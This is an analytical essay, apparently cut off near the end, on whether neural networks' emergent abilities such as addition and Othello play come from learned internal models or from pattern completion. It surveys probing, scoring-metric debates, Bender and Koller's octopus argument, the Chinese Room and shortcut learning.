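# Do Emergent Abilities in Neural Networks Come from Learned Internal Models or from Pattern Completion?

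## What is in dispute, and the terms needed

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Networks trained mainly to predict the next item in a sequence have turned out to be able to add numbers, follow the rules of games, write programs and prove theorems, and researchers disagree about how they do it. Some hold that such a network has learned an internal model of the task, meaning internal states that mirror the task's parts and relations and that the network uses to produce its answers. On this view, the network understands the task in some sense. Others hold that it completes patterns, meaning that it continues an input based on its similarity to training examples, without representing whatever produced those examples. Still others, including the critics who coined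 the phrase "stochastic parrot", hold that understanding requires something that training on text cannot supply, however good the answers get.

Addition illustrates the dispute well because everyone knows the rule. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. As of April 2026, the smallest entry that learned the task from examples had 62 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It got all 10,000 sums right in a test separate from its training data. It cannot simply have memorised the answers, because there are a hundred billion billion possible pairs of such numbers and 62 parameters cannot hold a table that large.

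How this network adds, and whether it understands addition, are harder to settle. Any network that adds must somehow line up the matching digits, add each pair and carry, but this one could do so in a way that no schoolchild would recognise. Even finding that it used the schoolchild's method would still leave open whether it understands addition. The contest lists separately the networks whose parameters a person worked out by hand, and the smallest of these, with 10 parameters, also scores 100%. The two networks behave alike from the outside, but it would be odd to say that the hand-built one understands addition.

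The entrants had tailored their networks to addition, which makes the case a little artificial. But the same puzzle arises with a general-purpose network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and in games outside the training set its top choice was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time.

### How the networks learn

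Both networks learned by next-token prediction. A token is one item from a fixed list, such as a word or piece of a word in a language model, a move in a game, or a digit in a sum. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the sequence so far, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that followed. The program writes text by picking a likely token, appending it and running the network again.

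A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence and updates it at every layer. As part of each update, an operation called attention mixes in information from other positions, weighted by their content. Several attention heads do this in parallel, so one head can link a pronoun to its noun while another finds a word to copy.

For chatbots this is only the first stage. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that pretraining on up to trillions of words yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the model further, first on example prompts and responses and then on human rankings of its answers. They now also reward models for solving mathematical and programming problems. A finished chatbot's abilities may therefore come in good part from direct training,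 so small networks trained on games or arithmetic are the cleaner test.

The training objective determines what a network is rewarded for, but not how the network earns the reward. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model trained to predict tokens must do nothing but predict tokens, and so cannot reason. Nor does the objective show that a network has learned an internal model, since the network might also predict well by recalling examples or by combining heuristics, which are narrow rules that give the right answer on some range of inputs without capturing the general principle. For example, the rule that two even numbers add up to an even number rules out half the candidates for the last digit. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists much the same possibilities for language models: approximate retrieval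 of memorised text, a great many brittle heuristics, or something like the robust models that people seem to use.

### Looking inside

Test scores alone seldom decide between these candidates. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A network can pass a test because the questions leaked into its training data, or fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Researchers therefore also examine the network's internal workings.

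As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers disagree about when a feature amounts to a concept. At a minimum, a concept groups varied instances of one thing and can be applied correctly or incorrectly.

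A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. If a probe can distinguish singular from plural using only the activations, then the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Experimenters test for that with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as the supposed content predicts. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects.

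A probe can detect only what the experimenter thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large list of features from the activations of the network being studied, and describes each set of activations as a combination of a few of those features. Researchers hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning, so that a person can read off which ones are active.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers have found circuits for subject–verb agreement, for example. The usual evidence for a circuit is that interfering with it changes the related behaviour in the expected way.

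### Three questions

People who argue about these networks often treat three separate questions as one: whether the network contains an internal model of the task, whether that model produces the behaviour, and whether having and using such a model would count as understanding.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, remark that they have watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what anyone was arguing about, and they offer definitions to fix this. ("World model" is the usual name in the literature for an internal model.) Let w be a state of the world, say a position on a game board. The network receives only some observation of it, α(w), such as the list of moves so far, and its earlier layers turn this into activations, f(α(w)). The network contains a model of the board if a simple function g recovers from those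 activations a simplified description of the world, φ(w), such as which squares hold which pieces:

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g must be simple because, with no limit on it, g could compute the board from the moves by itself, and its success would be no evidence about the network. In practice g is usually linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of activations.

Even with a simple g, two trivial cases remain. The model might already be present in the input, in which case the network has not learned it. Even plain counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough linear picture of some geography. Or the task might require the model, since a network trained to report the mood of a text will represent mood. Li and colleagues therefore require that no equally simple function can recover the model from the input or from the output.

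None of this shows that the network uses what it contains. The model might be in one part of the activations while the later layers draw only on another. Researchers can test whether the network uses the model by changing the activations and observing the output. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, so the network contained a very modest model of the reviewer's attitude. The researchers could make the network produce negative or positive text by fixing that unit at different values. The network therefore used the model, though only for part of the prediction task, because the reviewer's attitude does not by itself determine the next character.

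A system can also behave well without any internal model. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. In real networks the equation holds only approximately, and they suggest that many networks may combine an internal model with miscellaneous heuristics. One network can then use both an internal model and pattern completion, even on a single task, so the useful question is how much of the behaviour each explains.

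Models also differ in the range of questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that uses the solar system as its example. A lookup table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show the planets' relative positions at later times. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A map is enough to meet the definition above, so two researchers can both be right when one finds a map in a network and the other fails to find a simulator.

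The last term is "understanding", which Li and colleagues recommend dropping because it causes misunderstandings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the word, and concludes from evidence that a network relies on its representation of an Othello board that the network has a form of understanding of the state of the game. *Beyond World Models* (2025) examines that inference by considering whether tracking objects, their states and the changes between them is understanding of the human kind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding (roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks) from embodied, experiential understanding, and denies that language models have the second kind.

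How much the experiments matter depends on which of these views of understanding a person holds. Someone who thinks understanding requires grounding, the connection between symbols and the things outside language that they stand for, can accept every result about internal models and still deny that the network understands. Someone who thinks understanding is just doing the right thing reliably can conclude that the network understands without examining its internals. Probes and interventions can change the answer only for people who think understanding depends on what the network represents and how it uses those representations. This large group includes people on both sides of the dispute.

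### Two meanings of "emergent"

The abilities in dispute are usually called "emergent", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the wider sense, an ability is emergent if nobody trained for it directly. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) applies the word in this sense to language models that infer film titles from strings of emojis. Addition is emergent in a language model that picks it up from web pages, but not in the 62-parameter adder, which was trained on sums. How impressive such an ability is depends on the training data. Millière and Buckner observe that plausible chess moves from a language model are not so mysterious if its training text contained thousands of game transcripts.

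In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the word more narrowly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was one of their main examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, and only the version with 175 billion managed four and five digits. Jumps like these looked to many readers like the moment when a network begins to understand something.

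Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump can come from the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. If a network gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per digit | Digits right out of five, on average | Whole answer right |
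|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 90% |

From the first row to the second, the network gets one and a half more digits right per answer, and its score goes from near-failure to better than even. The effect is more extreme at lower accuracies. Doubling the per-digit accuracy from 0.20 to 0.40 raises the score from 0.03% to 1%, a change that would hardly show up on a test of a hundred questions. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one mishandled carry can spoil several digits, but the formula is close enough to reproduce the shape of the published curves.

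*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of these scores give per-digit accuracies of roughly 22%, 43% and 93%. These accuracies do not show the sharp jump seen in the original scores, because the third model is more than thirteen times the size of the second, and the gain per doubling in size is no faster between those two than between the first two.

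Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's outputs for multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as the models got larger. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

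Wei and colleagues had already raised the concern about scoring, and thought it was at best a partial explanation. Their caution has some merit, because a smoother score is not necessarily a more accurate one. An answer of 14,872 to a sum that equals 94,872 has four of five digits right but is off by 80,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering the task. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that some tasks still show a tipping point under continuous scoring. It occurs when the model's next-token prediction error falls below a certain level, regardless of the model's size. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still presents the sudden-threshold account and the scoring objection one after the other.

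Part of the trouble is that researchers usually train only one network at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that did not, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. As size increases, the ability jumps for some seeds and climbs steadily for others, while the share of successful runs rises gradually. The jumps are therefore real for individual seeds, but above a fairly low minimum, there is no particular size at which networks start to add successfully.

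The same researchers found two clusters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The networks in the lower cluster scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. Those in the upper cluster had learned the format, which is enough to score 25% by guessing.

### What a jump can and cannot reveal

Krakauer and colleagues think that the whole argument over sharpness misuses the word "emergent". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a new and more compact description of the system becomes possible. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water from a few bulk quantities such as pressure, without tracking individual molecules. This definition doesn't require a sudden change. A sudden change isn't enough for emergence either, since a program that fails until its author adds the last control loop also improves abruptly. For a neural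 network, they want researchers to identify compressed internal variables that the network uses and that explain its behaviour without reference to every weight. Observing behaviour from outside cannot establish that the network uses such variables, and they judged the evidence for emergent abilities in language models, including internal models, to be still incomplete.

They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable, but they would not call it intelligent because it cannot adapt one of its rules to make another.

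Some of this is a proposal about vocabulary, and machine-learning researchers may reasonably keep using the word in their own way. The demand for internal evidence matters more here, and recent work has begun to meet it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with snapshots saved throughout training. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one snapshot and the next, at a point that varied with the random seed. At that point, several attention heads acquired recognisable patterns, some attending to the previous token and others to the token to copy. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the snapshot from just before the jump,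 most of the ability appeared there too.

This ability appears abruptly, but it works by copying from earlier in the text, which few people would call a model of the world. Baherwani and colleagues also trained a transformer on an artificial task in which each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. A hidden table determines which three of the sixteen input bits count. Again the error fell in sudden steps, and each step came when the network learned one row of the table. These jumps did occur because the network was learning the structure behind the data, but on a graph of performance they look much the same as the jump that came from copying.

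Performance can also jump as training data or training time increases. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small network went quickly from failing at three-digit addition to doing it perfectly as the number of training examples grew. Some networks generalise suddenly, long after they have fitted their training examples. The same caution applies to all of these jumps.

Smooth improvement doesn't show which mechanism a network uses either. Accuracy per digit could rise from 0.60 to 0.90 to 0.98 because the network applies the carrying rule with fewer errors, or because it learns shortcuts for more kinds of sum. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to test the network on sums where the shortcuts and the rule give different answers, or examine its activations.

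## The view that text alone cannot give understanding

Some critics think that neither test scores nor activations could show that a language model understands what it writes, because the obstacle is the training data. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text there is. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, later helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", and much of the dispute over that phrase goes back to this paper.

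### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker is trying to get across or bring about. Understanding means recovering i from e. For example, a listener who understands "Open the window!" works out which window the speaker means and that the speaker wants it open.

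Listeners do this in two steps. They first go from the words to their standing meaning, the part that stays constant from one use to the next. A language such as English supplies a second relation, C, that pairs expressions with these standing meanings. Listeners then use what they know about the speaker and the situation to work out the intent. If a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", that person needs more than the standing meaning of the name to know to put a hand inside their coat. Bender and Koller hold that C also leads out of language, because a standing meaning must come with an interpretation, such as a way to check whether a sentence is true of a given world.

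They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. Such a system receives expressions but not the things that M and C relate them to. In their view, expressions alone carry too little information about those things for anyone to learn either relation. More text doesn't help, because it only adds expressions.

Someone who accepts the definitions can still question the step about information. People write mostly to talk about the world, so text contains traces of it. Word counts, for example, contain rough information about geography. Bender and Koller grant that language models learn aspects of grammar and of similarity between words, and they call what the models acquire a reflection of meaning. The disagreement is over how much a learner can understand from such traces, and Bender and Koller argue their side mainly through thought experiments.

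### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

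O handles small talk well. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O has never connected the words "rope" or "coconut" with any object. It may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B used to praise, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is content. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs to be told how to make a weapon from them. O cannot help because it has no idea what A means.

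Bender and Koller conclude from this that O doesn't understand A even while the deception works, because A supplies all the meaning. This follows fairly directly from their definition. They also predict that a sensitive enough test will eventually expose a system trained only on form. They tried the bear emergency on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. One of its five continuations was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and none of the others would have saved A either.

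They also prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". Its answers included "seven" and "six", and they judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". GPT-3 came out the same year. It also learned by predicting text, and its largest version got most three-digit additions right.

The prediction failed because a learner without meaning, in Bender and Koller's sense, can do more than memorise. It may learn rules, or an internal model, that produce good answers to new messages, as the 62-parameter adder does with new sums. Bender and Koller had reasoned that O, lacking meaning, would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly find new things to say.

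None of this refutes the claim about understanding, since O might get the sums right and still not understand them. Bender and Koller anticipated a case of this kind. They wrote that accurate translation by a system trained only to predict text in each of two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one might conclude instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That reply is consistent, but the more tasks a system can do without understanding, the less we can predict about its abilities from its lack of understanding.

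### Programs without results

Bender and Koller also give a narrower example, in which someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program and report the result. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a system that had learned what Java means would be able to do this. They agree that the test is ridiculous, because the text of the programs includes no information on how to execute them. In a companion example, a model gets English text and a large collection of photographs with nothing to connect the two, and is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

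Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count the tests as partial grounding, supplied in addition to the form of the code.

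Bender and Koller's concession is larger than they suggest. A unit test is text, so a network that predicts the next token can learn from a line stating that add(3, 5) should return 8 without any special equipment, because learning what "add" does will improve its predictions of other such lines. For code, then, some of what they place outside the form is in the text. Tutorials that print a program next to its output supply more of it.

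Nothing in ordinary prose does quite the same job for "coconut". A sentence that describes a coconut only offers more words.

### The dictionary and the Chinese Room

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol-grounding problem in 1990. Millière and Buckner explain that nobody can learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because it defines words in terms of other words, in a circle. Harnad imagined a person who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. A model trained on text alone seems to be in the same position.

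Bender and Koller think that connecting some words to the world would help a learner understand language. They point to children, who learn words best when a caregiver attends to the same object and names it. One study they cite notes that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show whether a very different learner, with vastly more text, could learn another way.

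John Searle's older Chinese Room argument reaches a more sweeping conclusion. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he hands back as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

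The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would come to understand Chinese. Searle could run it without coming to understand Chinese. So running a program is not enough.

Bender and Koller cite Searle with approval, but the two arguments have different implications for engineers. Bender and Koller object to the training data, and they expect that photographs or interaction could supply some of the missing meaning. Searle thinks that a machine could understand only if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, and that no program can confer these, whatever data it uses.

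An internal model would not have satisfied Searle either. His main target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Searle acknowledges that the program used a "representation" of the sort of information people have about restaurants, so it produced its answers from a small, hand-built model of its domain. He still held that it understood nothing, like his car and his adding machine. It is hard to see why he would have changed his mind if the program had learned the model from examples.

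The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle in the room is only a part, like the processor in a computer. On this view, the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would know only which symbols follow which, and not that the stories were about hamburgers.

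Some philosophers are not persuaded by this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block argue that memorising the rules would produce something like a second person in the same head, who speaks only Chinese. The English speaker's failure to understand Chinese would not be evidence about what this second person understands. Jack Copeland adds that modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch cricket balls, even though we can't solve them ourselves.

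Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. The complaint is fair, but Searle has to assume that he would be aware of any understanding that went on inside him, and Copeland's example gives some reason to doubt that. Each side relies on a premise that the other rejects, and no measurement of the room would settle which is right. Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply, appears to tie understanding to conscious feeling. For anyone who shares that view, experiments on activations can't settle much.

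### "Any model of the world"

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) included the argument about form in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a paper mostly about the risks of large language models, such as the biases they absorb from their training data. They argue that people readily find meaning in a model's output because human speakers have intentions and keep track of what their listeners think, and readers expect the same of any fluent text. But text from a language model, they say, "is not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world ...". It can't be, they argue, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms tend to combine,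 without reference to meaning.

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a May 2026 post answering what she regards as misconceptions, Bender says the phrase "stochastic parrot" has spread further than the paper it came from. She says the phrase is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis about them. Novel output doesn't refute it, she argues, since "stochastic" already implies remixing. She also allows that models trained on images as well as text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding, though very thinly.

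Bender is right about novelty, because shuffling words at random also produces new sentences, but it seldom produces correct ones. A sum of two three-digit numbers has well over a thousand possible answers, so "haphazardly" is a poor description of how a model that usually gives the right one works. *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life, quotes Bender telling an audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". This is false of addition if "chance" is meant in the statistical sense. Bender may have meant that nothing in the system aims at the truth, which is a different claim and much harder to test.

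The sentence from 2021 is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that nothing connects a network's internal structure, whatever that is, with the world, so the structure isn't a model *of* the world. This claim follows from the argument about form, and no probe could refute it. Or the sentence might mean that the text a network produces doesn't come from an internal model of what the text is about. Researchers can test this claim with probes and interventions, and have used both on networks trained on board games.

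The wording fits the testable reading at least as well. The sentence comes straight after an account of what is in human speakers' minds, and it rules out "any" model. On that reading, the reason given for the claim also fails to support it. The absence of a listener during training may show that a network has no communicative intent, but it doesn't show that the network has no model of the world, because modelling what a text is about is one way to predict how it continues.

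Bender's other writing treats the question as at least partly empirical. The 2021 paper cites experiments in which language models lost their apparent understanding once researchers removed misleading cues from the test data. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason, which is that the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. This hypothesis has to be tested against the same evidence as the claim it rivals. Bender also objects that claims about capabilities remain unsupported without a theory of how the system as built does better than chance. This is a reasonable demand, and researchers who look for circuits are trying to meet it.

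*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that language models lack a standing in human practice. A person who makes an assertion takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and bears the consequences if it fails. A model's output gets its standing entirely from the people who take it up and answer for it. Greater capability doesn't change this, and Fenoglio says explicitly that the account is designed so that no behavioural evidence could, though future institutions might conceivably give an artificial system such a standing. The account is compatible with every possible finding about internal models, so it doesn't help decide how a network adds numbers.

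The blogger segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, maintains that the 2020 argument applies to no major model since 2023, even if it is sound. Bender and Koller's own exceptions also limit its scope. They exempted systems trained on data that mark how pieces of text relate in meaning, and allowed that photographs or records of successful interaction could provide some grounding. Post-training is arguably another exception. The argument still covers base models and small networks trained only on game moves or sums.

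### Inherited reference and conceptual role

Two replies accept that a model has only text but deny that this prevents its words from having meaning. Millière and Buckner trace one of them to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that a word refers to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to an original naming. A speaker doesn't need to have met the thing or to know much about it. Someone who has only overheard the name "Ulaanbaatar" and thinks it is a mountain is still asking about the city when they ask how high Ulaanbaatar is. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, as long as the model counts as part of the linguistic community whose words it learned.

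The chief objection is that language models may lack the intentions that Kripke's account requires. In that account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Koch replies that the model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build it to continue past patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to cultural technologies such as libraries and printing presses, whose output gets its meaning from the people who wrote the source texts. They also raise a difficulty for their own view. Models seem able to make up names for new things, including parts of pictures they have just drawn in text characters, and a new name has no chain of earlier use behind it. Lederman and Mahowald respond that it may be right to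 credit a model with intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

If the reply succeeds, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts, because O got the word from A and B. But O still couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit or build the catapult. Inherited reference therefore answers the objection that a model's output is meaningless, but does little to answer the objection that the model doesn't understand it. Borg thinks that the output has meaning by deference to the community, but accepts that models lack the kind of mental directedness that conscious understanding requires.

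The other reply is that meaning lies in the relations between concepts. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning depends on its role in a network of inferences: what follows from it, what it rules out, and what counts as a reason for it. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to a clear instance of either. They think that text is rich in evidence about these roles, because people use the concepts when they write, and that language models' performance suggests the models are learning the roles.

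This comes closer to understanding, since grasping what follows from what is a large part of it, but it faces serious difficulties. If every connection contributes to meaning, a change anywhere in the network could change the meaning of everything. It is also unclear how roles among symbols alone could determine what would make a sentence true. Block, who developed the theory, wondered whether a conceptual role is a meaning or only something that helps to fix one. His version also required the roles to connect sensory input with behaviour, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense. Millière and Buckner mainly question whether the correlations a model learns are inferential roles at all. The fact that "therefore" often follows certain phrases doesn't make one claim support another.

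These objections apply more strongly to some concepts than to others. Much of what matters about "coconut" is what coconuts look like and what one can do with them, whereas most of what there is to know about "seven" or "prime" is how they connect to other concepts through inference.

### When the subject is itself formal

Bender and Koller meant their argument to cover abstract subjects. They allow that communicative intents can be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems, and they describe GPT-2's failure to add three and five as a failure to interpret language into an external world, "the world of arithmetic". But it is much less clear what a sum refers to outside the text than what a conversation about fruit refers to.

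The meaning of "three plus five" could be the value of the sum. This would match Bender and Koller's treatment of Java, where the meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. But a training set of completed sums contains both inputs and outputs. If such pairs can convey the meaning of a Java method called "add", they should also be able to convey the meaning of "+", and a network that completes new sums correctly has then learned a meaning from text. Bender and Koller might answer that "8" is only a numeral, whereas the meaning of "three plus five" is a number. But the output of a Java program is also a string of symbols, and schoolchildren too have encountered the number eight only through words, numerals and groups of eight things.

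Those groups are a better candidate. A child who can add knows that three coconuts and five more make eight. The 62-parameter adder can't apply its sums to anything, which is a good reason to deny that it understands addition as a child does. But mathematicians understand plenty of mathematics that has no use in the wider world.

In Othello, the thing outside the list of moves is presumably the board. Together with the rules, the list completely determines the position, and a person with a good memory can play from the notation alone. The Othello network received neither the board nor the rules and still almost never chose an illegal move, so the lists contained enough information for it to work out, by some method, which moves were allowed. The claim that form contains too little information is therefore false for the legality of Othello moves, though it is plausible for coconuts.

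Changing the labels shows the difference. Suppose A and B had used the word "coconut" for another fruit that played the same part in all their conversations. O would have received exactly the same messages and could never have discovered the difference. From text alone, O can at most learn how the things A and B talk about are related, not which things they are. I think the octopus story is right about this, whether or not O is ever caught. Now suppose every Othello record lettered the columns from right to left. The network would receive the same kind of data and learn the same relations, but nothing would be missing, because it is the same game under other names. Similarly, any ten signs that obey the rules for digits can serve as digits. The same is true of a proof in a formal language, where rules about symbols determine whether each step is valid.

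So for formal subjects, the argument from form can't show in advance that a network has failed to learn what its training data are about. A network might still fail by relying on a patchwork of heuristics, but someone would have to study it to find out.

Searle would not accept that learning those relations amounts to understanding, as his remark about the adding machine makes clear. But his thought experiment works less well for arithmetic. In the Chinese Room, he might follow the rules for years without suspecting that the symbols were about hamburgers. If the rules were instead for adding numbers in an unfamiliar notation, he could eventually recognize them as the rules of addition, and he would then understand what he was writing. Searle can reply that this understanding came from him and not from the rules, since he could recognize addition only because he already knew how to add. But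 then the rules lack whatever makes a person's grasp of addition more than the ability to carry it out, and more contact with the world outside the symbols would not obviously supply it.

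## The view that the abilities rest on shortcuts

Other critics accept that a network trained on text could learn a model of its task, but they think current networks mostly haven't. They argue that training rewards whatever predicts well, and that a large collection of heuristics often predicts well enough.

Heuristics of this kind, often called shortcuts, caused errors in neural networks long before chatbots. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network trained to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. It learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Another network played the Atari game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels, a change that a person who had learned the game would hardly have noticed.

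### The machine that looks everything up

A machine could in principle converse without even heuristics. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined one that searches a giant table for the conversation so far and gives the reply stored next to it. The table covers every possible exchange and all its replies are sensible, so nobody could tell the machine from an intelligent person by talking to it. Block thought the machine plainly had no intelligence. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes.

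Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Language models don't work this way either. Millière and Buckner point out that models store some training passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

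Still, if a lookup table could pass any conversational test, passing one can't by itself show that a system has a model of anything. As with sums, the informative cases are those where a shortcut and the rule give different answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

The stronger version of the view is that networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, meaning that they handle new cases well when those cases are similar to many training examples, and badly when the training data offer little or no support. For a network trained on sums of up to ten digits, a new ten-digit sum calls for interpolation and a twenty-digit sum for extrapolation. The 62-parameter adder's perfect score doesn't count against this version, because its test sums were no longer than its training sums.

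Similarity to the training data is hard to define. A twenty-digit sum differs in length from the training examples, but each column is added in the same way. Outsiders also seldom know what is in the trillions of words used to train a large model. Unless sceptics can measure similarity independently of the model's success, they can explain any result by calling successes interpolation and failures extrapolation.

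In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found such a measure by starting from the training objective, next-token prediction (or "autoregression"). They had first argued in a 2023 preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, that models that learn to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. The 2024 paper tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve.

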